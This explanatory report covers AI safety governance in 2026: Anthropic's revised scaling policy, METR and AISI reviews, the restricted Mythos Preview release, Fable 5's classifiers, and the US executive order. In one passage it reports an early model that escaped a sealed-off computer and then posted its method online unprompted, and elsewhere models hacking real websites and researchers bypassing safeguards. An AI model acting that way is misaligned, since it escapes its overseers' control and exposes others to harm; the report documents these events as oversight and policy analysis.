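In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz credits Anthropic with announcing the change before it had broken the promise in practice, but he still thinks it went back on its word. People had relied on the promise when deciding whether to work for Anthropic or support it, and the reversal makes it harder for anyone, including other laboratories and governments, to trust the next one. He would now describe Anthropic's stated plans as intentions. He also rejects the view that the old exception already allowed the change, because it let the company lower its requirements only if a rival had crossed a threshold or was about to, whereas Anthropic is now willing to cross one first.

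Much of the dispute is about how firm the promise had sounded. Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher at Anthropic, had once rebuked a critic for doubting it, saying that the conditions for a pause were "very clear". Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who researches AI governance, says Anthropic used its commitments to recruit people worried about safety, and to argue for voluntary promises at a time when governments were more open to regulation. Hubinger maintains that he was only describing what the conditions were, not predicting that they would never change. Drake Thomas, another employee, conceded that Anthropic and many of its staff had made the commitments sound firmer than they were, and that this showed "pretty poor judgement".

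Habryka nevertheless thinks Anthropic was right to drop the old policy, because it was unworkable and the company should never have published it. Mowshowitz doesn't insist that the company pause merely because it once said it would. Both argue that a company should face consequences for breaking a promise even when breaking it is the right decision. Otherwise a company risks nothing by making a promise, and a government has little reason to accept that promise in place of a law.

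Chris Painter of METR liked the policy's emphasis on public reporting, but feared that without fixed thresholds the danger could rise slowly and never set off an alarm.

Williams and Freund had mixed views. Their first reaction was "rather negative", chiefly because they thought Anthropic had become more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They became less critical because they had never expected Anthropic to pause, and because the alternatives looked worse. Anthropic could have kept the promise and fallen behind, or kept it on paper and later used the exception. They preferred an open admission with better reporting. They also thought the company could have promised more without giving up much, for instance minimum staffing for its roadmap goals or a board vote before releasing very capable models. If the problem is collective action, they argued, Anthropic should campaign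 harder for regulation.

They made their final verdict depend on how Anthropic used the new policy and how other companies reacted. The reaction was discouraging, since by July most of the companies that had pledged to pause unilaterally had weakened or dropped the pledge. The other companies may have had their own reasons, but Anthropic had given them a respectable precedent.

### What METR found

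METR piloted outside review in October 2025, before the new policy existed. It saw both the redacted and unredacted drafts of an Anthropic report on sabotage, obtained further evidence from the company and judged the redactions justified on balance (METR, 2025). METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) found that the evidence on Claude Opus 4.6 was "generally clearly represented" but that more analysis would have helped in some places.

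The next review was much more critical. Anthropic's February risk report had rated the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research as "very low". METR (2026) concluded in May that the report did not adequately support this rating. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of internal use of the model. METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse, and its own research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". More fundamentally, its argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could fully automate it.

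METR would probably have disagreed with the rating if it had relied on Anthropic's report alone. It accepted the rating because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. Anthropic planned to amend the report, but METR's updated *Review of “Risks from automated R&amp;D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* reached the same conclusion about the argument.

METR's review is the best evidence that the new arrangement can work. Anthropic handed over unpublished material although the policy did not yet require a review, and METR publicly faulted Anthropic's reasoning. METR still found that the model was probably safe, but for reasons Anthropic hadn't properly given. However, the review came out about ten weeks after the report, and by then Anthropic had superseded the model with the far more capable Mythos Preview.

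### The August report

The second report, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), came out on 14 August and covered the period up to 15 July. It raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models (those whose internal reasoning is unethical or at odds with what the company intended) from "very low" to "low". It also revealed an unreleased model, Model 2, that Anthropic meant to use only internally. In a test of how well models could substitute for the company's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8%, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview.

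The argument about misalignment has eight main claims. Anthropic first argues that its models are bad at acting covertly, for example at working through a problem without leaving a trace in their written reasoning. It then argues that the misalignment it knows about does little harm, and that it would probably have noticed any severe misalignment that appeared across many situations. It argues that a model that misbehaved only in rare circumstances would be harder to find, but that monitoring would probably catch it before it did catastrophic damage. Anthropic acknowledges that many of the later claims fail if the first one is wrong.

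Mowshowitz accepts most of the claims for current models but argues that Anthropic has not considered enough ways things could go wrong. He is also sceptical of its monitoring. During tests, models had unintended access to the open internet in 141,006 instances, and three incidents involved hacking real websites. Anthropic noticed only when an incident at OpenAI prompted it to review its records.

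The most awkward disclosure was a gap in Anthropic's use of its weapons classifiers, the one major safeguard it had promised to maintain whatever its competitors did. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the gap lasted from May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed the classifiers, until April 2026. Anthropic had not noticed it when it wrote the February report. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on a security blog, the company retroactively changed its assessment for known types of weapon.

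METR's published reviews had dealt with sabotage and automated research, so they would not have caught this lapse. An outside tester trying to break the public product would also have missed it, because the filters were working there. But the old policy did not reveal the lapse in the nine months it was in force after the classifiers launched, while the new one required Anthropic to report it once the company knew. Mowshowitz, who had been sceptical of risk reports, wrote in August that he had been wrong about them, because Anthropic was revealing alarming things it didn't have to disclose. But he noted that the trust had not used its new power to request an outside review.

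### A threshold met and a release paused

In August, Anthropic believed that AI had significantly sped up its research but had not yet doubled its pace, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). By the autumn, as it prepared to sell shares to the public, it warned in its prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for automated research. On 10 November it amended the prospectus to say that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the explanation that the finding rested on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". On 9 November, Anthropic had stated in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that this model did not meet the threshold, though the assessment was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the policy counts a doubling that Anthropic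 expects as well as one it has observed.

This supports the argument about incentives. Such a finding could have forced Anthropic to pause under the old policy. Under the new one, the company announced it before any single released model had clearly reached the threshold, even though it had made the definition stricter in July. Another explanation is that companies selling shares have strong legal reasons to disclose risks to investors. Either way, critics who suspected that Anthropic would keep rewriting the threshold to avoid crossing it were wrong in this case.

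The finding also exposed a gap in the rules for outside review. Review becomes compulsory when a heavily redacted report covers a *model* that has crossed the threshold. Anthropic had said that the company had met the threshold but that its newest released model had not. Read literally, the rules would let it publish a heavily redacted report on that model without a compulsory review, though the trust could ask for one.

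Then, on 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) presented the company's voluntary steps alongside principles for legislation. The pause went against the expectation that a company freed from its promise would never hold back, but it was narrower than the promise, which had covered training as well as release. Under version 3.4, Anthropic can end such a pause whenever it likes, unless one of the situations in the appendix on competitors applies.

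Mowshowitz had said in the spring that he would publicly admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for a long time even though doing so seriously hurt the company. In early December it was too soon to tell whether Anthropic would meet that condition.

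## Claude Mythos Preview and the decision to restrict its release

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced its most capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, but did not put it on general sale. The model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that Anthropic offered it only to selected organisations that maintain important software, and only for cybersecurity work, under a programme called Project Glasswing. In *Claude Mythos*, Mowshowitz could name only one other model that its developer had at first kept from the public entirely, OpenAI's GPT-2. OpenAI had acted out of general caution because it didn't know what GPT-2 might do, whereas Anthropic was worried about a specific danger. Mowshowitz thought a public release would have exposed unknown flaws in nearly all the world's software to attackers.

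### A judgement outside the policy

In a footnote to the model's system card, Anthropic stated that its decision to restrict the model's release "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". Version 3.1 of the policy, which had taken effect five days earlier, had four capability thresholds, none of them for hacking. Anthropic assessed Mythos Preview against all four and concluded that catastrophic risk remained low. It expected the risk from novel weapons to stay low even if it released the model to everyone.

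The policy therefore did not prevent a general release, but it required Anthropic to publish a discussion of how such a capable model changed its last risk report. The company included one in the system card. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required*, a critic's post, argues that Anthropic missed the deadline.

Version 3.1 had also clarified that Anthropic could pause development or deployment in situations the policy didn't cover. This doesn't require the company to pause, and the company hardly needed permission to do so.

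Anthropic had once come closer to a written limit on hacking. According to *Responsible Scaling*, by the think tank IAPS, the model card for Claude 3 set an ASL-3 boundary for cyber tests, as it did for biology and self-replication. The version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy that dropped cyber operations took effect on 24 February 2026, the same day Anthropic gave its staff an early version of Mythos Preview. The dates don't prove that Anthropic knew how well the model could hack when it removed cyber operations from the policy.

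Anthropic's separate framework, published under California's SB 53, still covers "cyber offense" and sorts capabilities into tiers. In February the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) noted that every member of this industry body had a framework naming advanced cyber threats as a key risk. But when Anthropic explained why it was withholding the model, it did not cite any tier of its SB 53 framework and wrote that it had "elected" to restrict access.

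*Anthropic is really pushing the frontier*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, contains two readings of the footnote. The first is that the policy had failed to stop a dangerous release, so the company had to step in. The second is that Anthropic had found a specific threat that called for a limited release but was unrelated to the dangers the policy was written for. The second is closer to Anthropic's own account, but it also supports much of the first, because it means a policy for managing catastrophic risks did not cover the risk that worried Anthropic most that spring.

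Supporters of voluntary arrangements can fairly point out that Anthropic held back a valuable product when no rule required it to. Under a rigid list of thresholds, a less careful company might have concluded that it was free to sell the model. But because the decision rested on Anthropic's own judgement, Anthropic could also reverse it. The company had not committed to any condition for ending the restriction, so outsiders couldn't tell in April what would have to change before the public got a model this capable.

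The restriction also didn't apply inside the company. For the first time, Anthropic delayed wide staff use of a model for 24 hours to test it for misaligned behaviour. Those tests missed some problems. In a later experiment, a tester told an early version to break out of a sealed-off computer and message a researcher. It did both, then posted details of its method on obscure public websites without being asked. Anthropic admitted that it had not understood the level of risk when it first used these versions internally.

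### OpenAI's cyber category

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, by contrast, covers cybersecurity, with the same High and Critical levels as for biology. By August 2026, OpenAI was treating its newest general-purpose models as High in this category.

Mythos Preview would have been a strong candidate for at least OpenAI's High rating, since Anthropic thought a broad release could speed up attacks. But OpenAI could have sold a model rated High immediately if it judged its safeguards sufficient, so on this point Anthropic's decision, which no written rule required, was stricter than OpenAI's rule. The advantage of OpenAI's rule is that outsiders know beforehand what the company must do at each level, although they still depend on OpenAI to choose the level.

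### What Anthropic claimed

To succeed, an attacker usually has to find a flaw in the software, called a vulnerability, and then write code that takes advantage of it, called an exploit. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's makers don't yet know about. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview could find zero-days in major operating systems and web browsers and exploit them with little human help.

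One of Anthropic's tests used crashes that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found in version 147 of the Firefox browser. Mozilla had since fixed the underlying flaws. Anthropic gave each model 50 categories of these crashes and five attempts at each. To succeed fully, a model had to use a crash to run its own code. Mythos Preview could do this with four different bugs, while Opus 4.6 could do it with only one, and unreliably. The test left out the browser's process sandbox and some other defences, so these exploits alone would not have taken over an ordinary user's computer.

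Older tests had become too easy. Mythos Preview solved each of 35 challenges from a public hacking benchmark in all ten attempts, and Anthropic concluded that the benchmark was no longer very informative about leading models. This also makes it harder to write a cyber threshold, because a fixed score can be out of date within a year or two.

### AISI's evaluation

Almost nobody outside Project Glasswing could check these claims, but AISI had access to the model and published its results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

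AISI began with capture-the-flag challenges like those it had used in 2024, but much harder. On expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on average across five runs. The model could use up to 50 million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) in these runs.

These challenges test single skills, whereas a real attack joins many steps together. AISI had therefore built a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones", in which an attacker must complete 32 steps, from looking around the network to taking it over. AISI estimates that this would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model. It did not finish a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which includes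 industrial control equipment. Because it got stuck on the ordinary computer systems, the result is little evidence of how well it could attack the equipment.

AISI's testers had told the model to attack and had given it access to the network. The simulations had no active defenders, lacked common security tools and imposed no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded that the model could at least attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once it had a way in, but AISI could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. Results were still improving at the limit of 100 million tokens, so an attacker who could pay for more might do better.

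In May, AISI tested a newer version. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, quotes AISI's finding that the model finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that Anthropic's partners also had this version. The first set of scores had therefore understated the capabilities of the model the partners were using.

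AISI's main contribution for outsiders was an independent measurement of the model. AISI had given other companies' models the same tests, so readers could see that Mythos Preview was a real advance and not just good marketing. The tests also showed where it failed. But AISI's published results didn't cover Anthropic's most alarming claim, about unknown flaws in widely used operating systems and browsers. They also didn't settle whether the restriction was necessary. AISI had no threshold to apply, because Anthropic hadn't written one into its policy.

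### Epoch AI's review

In June the research group Epoch AI collected the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). The group combined about fifteen benchmarks, including AISI's, into one index and compared each model's score with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval of three to thirteen months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

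Some sceptics had argued that Mythos Preview was no better than GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had launched without causing a catastrophe. Epoch AI found that they were partly right, because some published scores came from an early version of Mythos Preview that was close to GPT-5.5. The version that partners received in April was much stronger. Several older benchmarks also couldn't show the difference, because both models scored near the maximum.

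Most of these benchmarks measure exploit writing, and the evidence on discovering vulnerabilities is weaker. The number of serious vulnerabilities recorded among 21 notable organisations was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. This increase doesn't prove a leap in ability, because Anthropic was providing up to $100 million in credits to Project Glasswing, and far more searching would turn up more flaws even with an older model. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms in curl, heavily audited software that its maintainers had already checked with several AI tools. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than the earlier tools.

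Epoch AI concluded that the improvement in writing exploits was large and that the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear, though Mythos Preview seemed to waste less of people's time on false alarms. This supports the restriction, because the model's clearest advance was in a skill that attackers need more than defenders do. Defenders can repair a flaw without writing an exploit for it, but attackers have to exploit the flaw after finding it.

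### Claude Fable 5

On 9 June, nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public. It came in two forms with identical weights. Claude Mythos 5, for trusted partners, had the relevant safeguards lifted. Claude Fable 5, for everyone else, had extra classifiers for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, among other subjects. When the classifiers detect such a request, they send it to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 instead of letting Fable 5 answer. *Behold Mythos!* notes that users receive a message when this happens.

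Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026) reports that Dianne Na Penn, Anthropic's head of product management, gave the company's increased confidence in its safeguards as the main reason for releasing Mythos 5 in June. Anthropic had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards in the month before the launch. The underlying model was no less dangerous than Mythos Preview, and scored modestly higher on hacking tests.

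Anthropic had partly announced the change in advance. In April, it let Project Glasswing partners use Mythos Preview with classifiers that monitored their requests but did not block them. It said that in a general release it would block prohibited uses and, in many or most cases, high-risk requests that could serve either attackers or defenders. That amounts to a loose if-then commitment, though it appeared in a system card and set no standard for how well the blocking had to work.

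After the launch, Anthropic described how the classifiers should treat different requests.

| Kind of request | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block all of them |
| High-risk dual use | Writing exploits, authorised test attacks, finding flaws that other widely available models can't find | Block until Anthropic can limit access to people it knows are legitimate |
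| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can already find | Allow many, but block a large share as a precaution |
| Benign | Secure coding, debugging, installing patches, analysing malware | Allow, apart from false alarms |

The precautions affect ordinary users. Mowshowitz estimated in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that the new safeguards were triggered about 5% of the time and called them overeager. Anthropic also began keeping business customers' data for 30 days to help detect misuse.

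### Who checked the safeguards

More outsiders examined the June decision than examine a typical launch. Anthropic's system card includes AISI's tests of the model's hacking ability and safeguards, an external bug bounty, and attacks by other outside testers. Anthropic concluded that the cyber safeguards were extremely difficult, though not impossible, to break.

Researchers at Amazon soon bypassed Fable 5's safeguards with prompts that got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Their report led the US government to impose export controls on 12 June, which kept both models offline for most of the month. Anthropic replied in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that weaker models, including Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. If so, the bypass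 gave attackers no new capability. Anthropic still trained another classifier, which it said blocked the technique more than 99% of the time but interfered with routine coding more often.

CAISI tested the safeguards before and after this change. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both versions were "extraordinarily strong". That is encouraging, but it is the company's summary of a government test. For Mythos Preview, AISI published its own account of the tasks, the number of attempts and the limitations.

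Nobody outside Anthropic had set the level of protection that would justify a general release. The institutes could report how hard the safeguards were to break, and Anthropic decided that this was hard enough. Afterwards, it began drafting a common scale for jailbreak severity with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft scale runs from 0 to 4 and is based on how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use and how easily others could discover it. This is a useful step towards a written cyber standard, but it doesn't specify how capable a model has to be before it needs safeguards.

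The scale also rates jailbreaks against a baseline of tools already available, so a jailbreak that adds nothing to them gets the lowest rating, however dangerous those tools have become. Similarly, Anthropic intends Fable 5's classifiers to block the discovery of flaws only when other widely available models couldn't find them. In 2023, by contrast, it excluded rival language models from the baseline for its weapons threshold. Including them is easier to justify in cybersecurity, where defenders benefit from the same tools, but it means Anthropic's restrictions should loosen as other companies' models improve.

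### How much time a restriction buys

Withholding a model or filtering its answers works only until attackers can get the same ability elsewhere. Models with downloadable weights are the most important other source, because users can remove the safeguards and no company can withdraw the copies. AISI estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones in hacking by four to seven months. Counting from 7 April, that would put an open-weight equivalent of Mythos Preview between early August and early November 2026.

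The true figure may be higher, because Mythos Preview was an unusually large advance. If open-weight developers follow the general trend rather than the best single model, Epoch AI's estimate suggests adding about seven months, so the delay would be 11 to 14 months and end between March and June 2027. This calculation is rough, and the wide interval around Epoch AI's estimate could move the dates by several months either way. The lag has also shrunk since 2025.

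Releasing Fable 5 did not use up that time, provided its safeguards held, because only trusted partners could use the same model without the safeguards. Other closed models shortened Anthropic's lead more quickly. GPT-5.5 also completed one of AISI's simulated attacks that spring, although OpenAI could still monitor its users and end their access.

A delay of several months is worth having if defenders use it. Glasswing partners could search their own code with the model and repair what they found, but everyone else has to install those repairs, and many organisations are slow to do so. AISI advised organisations to apply security updates regularly, control who has access to their systems and keep comprehensive logs. The owners of the weakly defended networks that Mythos Preview could already attack are the most likely to have neglected these measures, and most of them had no access to the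 model.

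## The US testing centre and the executive order of June 2026

CAISI, the American centre that tested Fable 5's safeguards, has access to unreleased models because their developers allow it. It announced its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024, when it was still the US AI Safety Institute, and that autumn it tested both companies' models alongside AISI. It still relies on such agreements, but in June 2026 President Trump told national security officials to set their own capability threshold, and by the end of the month the administration was deciding which customers could have OpenAI's newest model.

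### Two changes of name

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced on 3 June 2025 that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". He nevertheless left CAISI much of the institute's testing work. It would make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations, concentrating on "demonstrable risks" in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It would also assess foreign models, look for backdoors in those from adversary countries, and track international competition.

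CAISI also has to guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. This fits badly with its other tasks, because the same small office that looks for dangers in American models also defends their makers against foreign rules. There is no sign that this has softened a test result, but CAISI publishes so few results on American models that outsiders would struggle to tell.

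The agreements continued after the centre changed its name. CAISI renegotiated those with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*.

The second change came in September 2026, when Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence". Some agencies still use the old term, according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026), which also reports the order. CAISI's official page is now headed *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The list of tasks below the heading is nearly identical to Lutnick's, with "SI" in place of "AI", and the page's news items still use the name CAISI.

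### What the agreements allow

The agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI date from 5 May 2026. They let CAISI test models before and after release. Later testing is useful because attackers keep inventing jailbreaks and companies keep changing their filters. Developers often supply versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed. The agreements also support testing in classified settings, where testers can use secret information about weapons or hacking. Staff from other agencies may take part, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts on AI and national security that CAISI convenes.

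NIST says the purpose is to share information, encourage "voluntary product improvements" and keep the government informed about what AI can do. Its announcement mentions no minimum period of access, no duty for companies to fix problems the testers find, and no right for CAISI to publish its findings.

NIST does not say how many of the 40-odd evaluations completed by then are public. The two joint reports of 2024 are, as is an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model that NIST says CAISI tested in April 2026. CAISI later published an assessment of another Chinese open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which came out in June, after the count of 40. CAISI could download both models without an agreement. For the unreleased American models that the agreements are mainly for, the public usually has to rely on what the developer chooses to share, as with CAISI's praise for Fable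 5's safeguards.

### How a model becomes "covered"

Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026) on 2 June. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), the order had stalled for weeks because of infighting over how strict and how mandatory its testing programme should be. Section 3 gave officials 60 days to produce a classified method for measuring models' hacking ability and a voluntary framework for developers.

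The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA first develop a "classified benchmarking process" and a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides whether a model qualifies, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. Officials share the assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company is not guaranteed to see its own model's results.

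Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days, and the two sides can choose "trusted partners" who will get the model early to protect critical infrastructure.

The government's access can begin at most 30 days before the date the developer plans to give the model to those partners, not 30 days before the public launch. The order sets no minimum. If it had applied to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic offered to partners on 7 April 2026, the government's access could have begun on 8 March, three months before a model of the same class reached the public. A draft from May would have allowed up to 90 days, while some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

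The order does not mention CAISI, the government office with the most experience of testing commercial models. The officials writing the tests must consult the Commerce Secretary, through the director of NIST, a requirement that BGR notes was missing from the May draft. On paper, CAISI therefore has an indirect advisory role in setting the government's threshold.

The threshold also covers only hacking, so a model that gave novices a great deal of help with a biological weapon could fall below it. That spring, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had thresholds for biological weapons but none for cyberattacks.

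The order covers models capable enough to be worth examining, but it does not define a bad result or attach any consequence to one. It does not require a safeguard, set a standard that safeguards must meet or let anyone postpone a release. Section 3 ends by ruling out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Another section tells officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to covered models where appropriate. Organisations of this sort had no access to Mythos Preview, and the order's provisions reflect both their need for the most capable hacking models and the danger those models pose.

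*Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, describes the scheme as "voluntary in form", but with classified benchmarks and a review window that the government manages.

### The unpublished framework

The government finished the framework on time. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that White House staff went through it on 4 August with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others, and that the companies there agreed to it. The administration did not plan to publish the framework and would share the details only with participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

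Most of what outsiders know comes from people briefed on those meetings. Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that a covered model must be closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, and that the framework doesn't clearly define the last two. Excluding open models is convenient for testers, since nobody can recall a model once its weights are public, but for the same reason open models most need testing before release. The framework also excludes the Chinese open-weight models that worry US officials, although CAISI can test those after they are released.

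The White House reportedly encouraged companies to submit models as close to launch as possible. A near-final version lets testers realistically assess the safeguards that customers will face, but the government may see the model only after the developer has used it internally for months. The framework seems to address part of this problem, because models under review would be kept in high-security storage, with detailed logs of who used them and limits on employee access. If the reports are right, those limits are the scheme's closest equivalent to a safeguard triggered by a threshold, though they would last no longer than the review.

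Protect Democracy, a non-profit, requested the text under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. It also asked which companies took part and what legal authority the government relied on. Allen (2026) argues in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that the executive branch was choosing which companies could release products, and to whom, with no oversight from Congress or the public. The first documents arrived within two weeks. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, describes 132 pages in which officials had blacked out almost everything except the names of two people involved.

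On 30 October, the government refused to release any part of another 30 records. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the index that officials had to provide. One record is the seven-page framework, dated 31 July. Another is a draft executive order from May, which the government cites as the record covering its legal authority. The remaining 28 are messages to AI companies about trusted partners. In its letter, the government warned that disclosure "reasonably could be expected to cause grave damage to national security".

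This is plausible for the benchmark. Developers could train their models to do well or badly on a published test, and AISI keeps its own tests confidential for similar reasons. A list of the organisations that hold a powerful hacking model would also interest foreign spies. It is much harder to see how publishing how long a review lasts, which officials take part or what a company agrees to when it joins could endanger anyone. By November neither the framework nor the threshold was public.

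People who otherwise disagree about AI regulation objected to the secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants enforceable rules, said that a rulebook doesn't work if only technology companies know what is in it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who objected to the burden on industry, called the arrangement a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Smaller developers worry that customers will prefer models that look government-approved. It was also unclear whether any foreign government could be a trusted partner. This mattered to AISI, whose early access to American models broke down in 2026.

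### GPT-5.6 and the word "voluntary"

The administration began making decisions about particular models long before the framework was ready. On 12 June, after Amazon's researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards, the Commerce Department barred foreigners from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In response, Anthropic blocked both models for all customers. It objected that a "narrow range of potential jailbreaks" was no reason to take products off the market, according to DigitalToday. Two weeks later the government let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to roughly 100 companies and federal agencies, and Fable 5 returned a few days later, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*.

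Nobody called that episode voluntary. It was an export-control directive, made under powers separate from the June order, and Anthropic had to comply.

OpenAI's case is harder to classify. In late June, the White House's cybersecurity and science policy offices asked the company to release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of government-approved partners. According to Axios, this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. A source told Axios that officials made the request because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability and they wanted to be sure the safeguards were adequate. Lutnick discussed the model with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and wanted to know that all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved it.

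OpenAI complied with the request and publicly confirmed that customers would first need clearance from the government (Fortune, 2026). About 20 organisations got the model at the start, and Altman told staff that officials were approving access "customer by customer" (Quartz, 2026). But OpenAI also said that government control over access should not become "the long-term default" (RANE, *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing*, 2026).

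CAISI then ran further tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. On 7 July OpenAI announced a general release for 9 July, 13 days after the limited release began. Axios' *Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) reported that the administration had given the company a "green light". A White House official disputed this, saying, "No such permission is required or granted." The official said that decisions about a release's timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies", that all the testing and meetings were voluntary, and that the June order prohibits mandatory licensing.

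The denial is accurate about the order, which gives nobody the power to approve a release. The request followed work that OpenAI and the government had been doing on the launch since before the action against Anthropic, and it delayed the company by about two weeks. No company is known to have suffered for refusing such a request.

But no company is known to have refused. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.6 gets the same banhammer treatment as Anthropic's Mythos* cites a source who said that Washington had cautioned OpenAI against releasing the model without approval. OpenAI also received its request 13 days after the government had forced a competitor's best models off the market. A government that has shown it can shut down a product overnight may not need to threaten companies to get them to comply.

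The denial also concerned permission to release a model, which is different from deciding who may use it early. The best evidence on early access comes from the index the government produced for the lawsuit, which describes the 28 messages as identifying "trusted partners cleared for pre-release access to a covered model". The earliest message dates from 25 June, more than five weeks before the framework was complete, and the latest from 17 September. The order provides for companies and the government to select partners together, but OpenAI's and Altman's accounts describe something closer to the government selecting them from the company's customer list.

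In July, CNBC reported that this was becoming permanent. According to *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026), a programme called Gold Eagle would require government approval of Anthropic's partner list for Project Glasswing and OpenAI's for a similar scheme, Daybreak. Quartz (2026) described Gold Eagle as a clearinghouse with authority over which partners receive new models. The June order had called for a cybersecurity clearinghouse, but the tasks it listed for that body were coordinating the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches. The White House again described participation as voluntary.

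Critics on the left and right concluded that the United States had created a licensing system without passing a law. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary "in name only". The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) took much the same view in June, before the framework existed. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, warned that limiting access to the best American models departed from the strategy of winning the race through innovation, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026).

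"Licensing" is a slightly too strong word for this. A licensing system has published criteria, a body that applies them and a way to appeal, and a company that meets the criteria is entitled to a licence. OpenAI had none of these protections in June. On the evidence so far, it received a request that it was legally free to decline, although declining would have been very difficult in practice.

### A threshold for testing and a threshold for safeguards

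The table compares the order with the High level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

| | OpenAI's High threshold | The government's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets it | OpenAI | National security officials, led by the NSA |
| Who decides whether a model has crossed it | OpenAI's management, on its safety group's advice | The director of the NSA |
| What crossing it triggers | Safeguards before release | An opportunity for up to 30 days of government access, and a joint choice of early users |
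| What the public can read | The definition and the company's test results | The order, but not the tests, the threshold or the framework |
| Who checks the safeguards | OpenAI, with outside testers it invites | The order assigns nobody |

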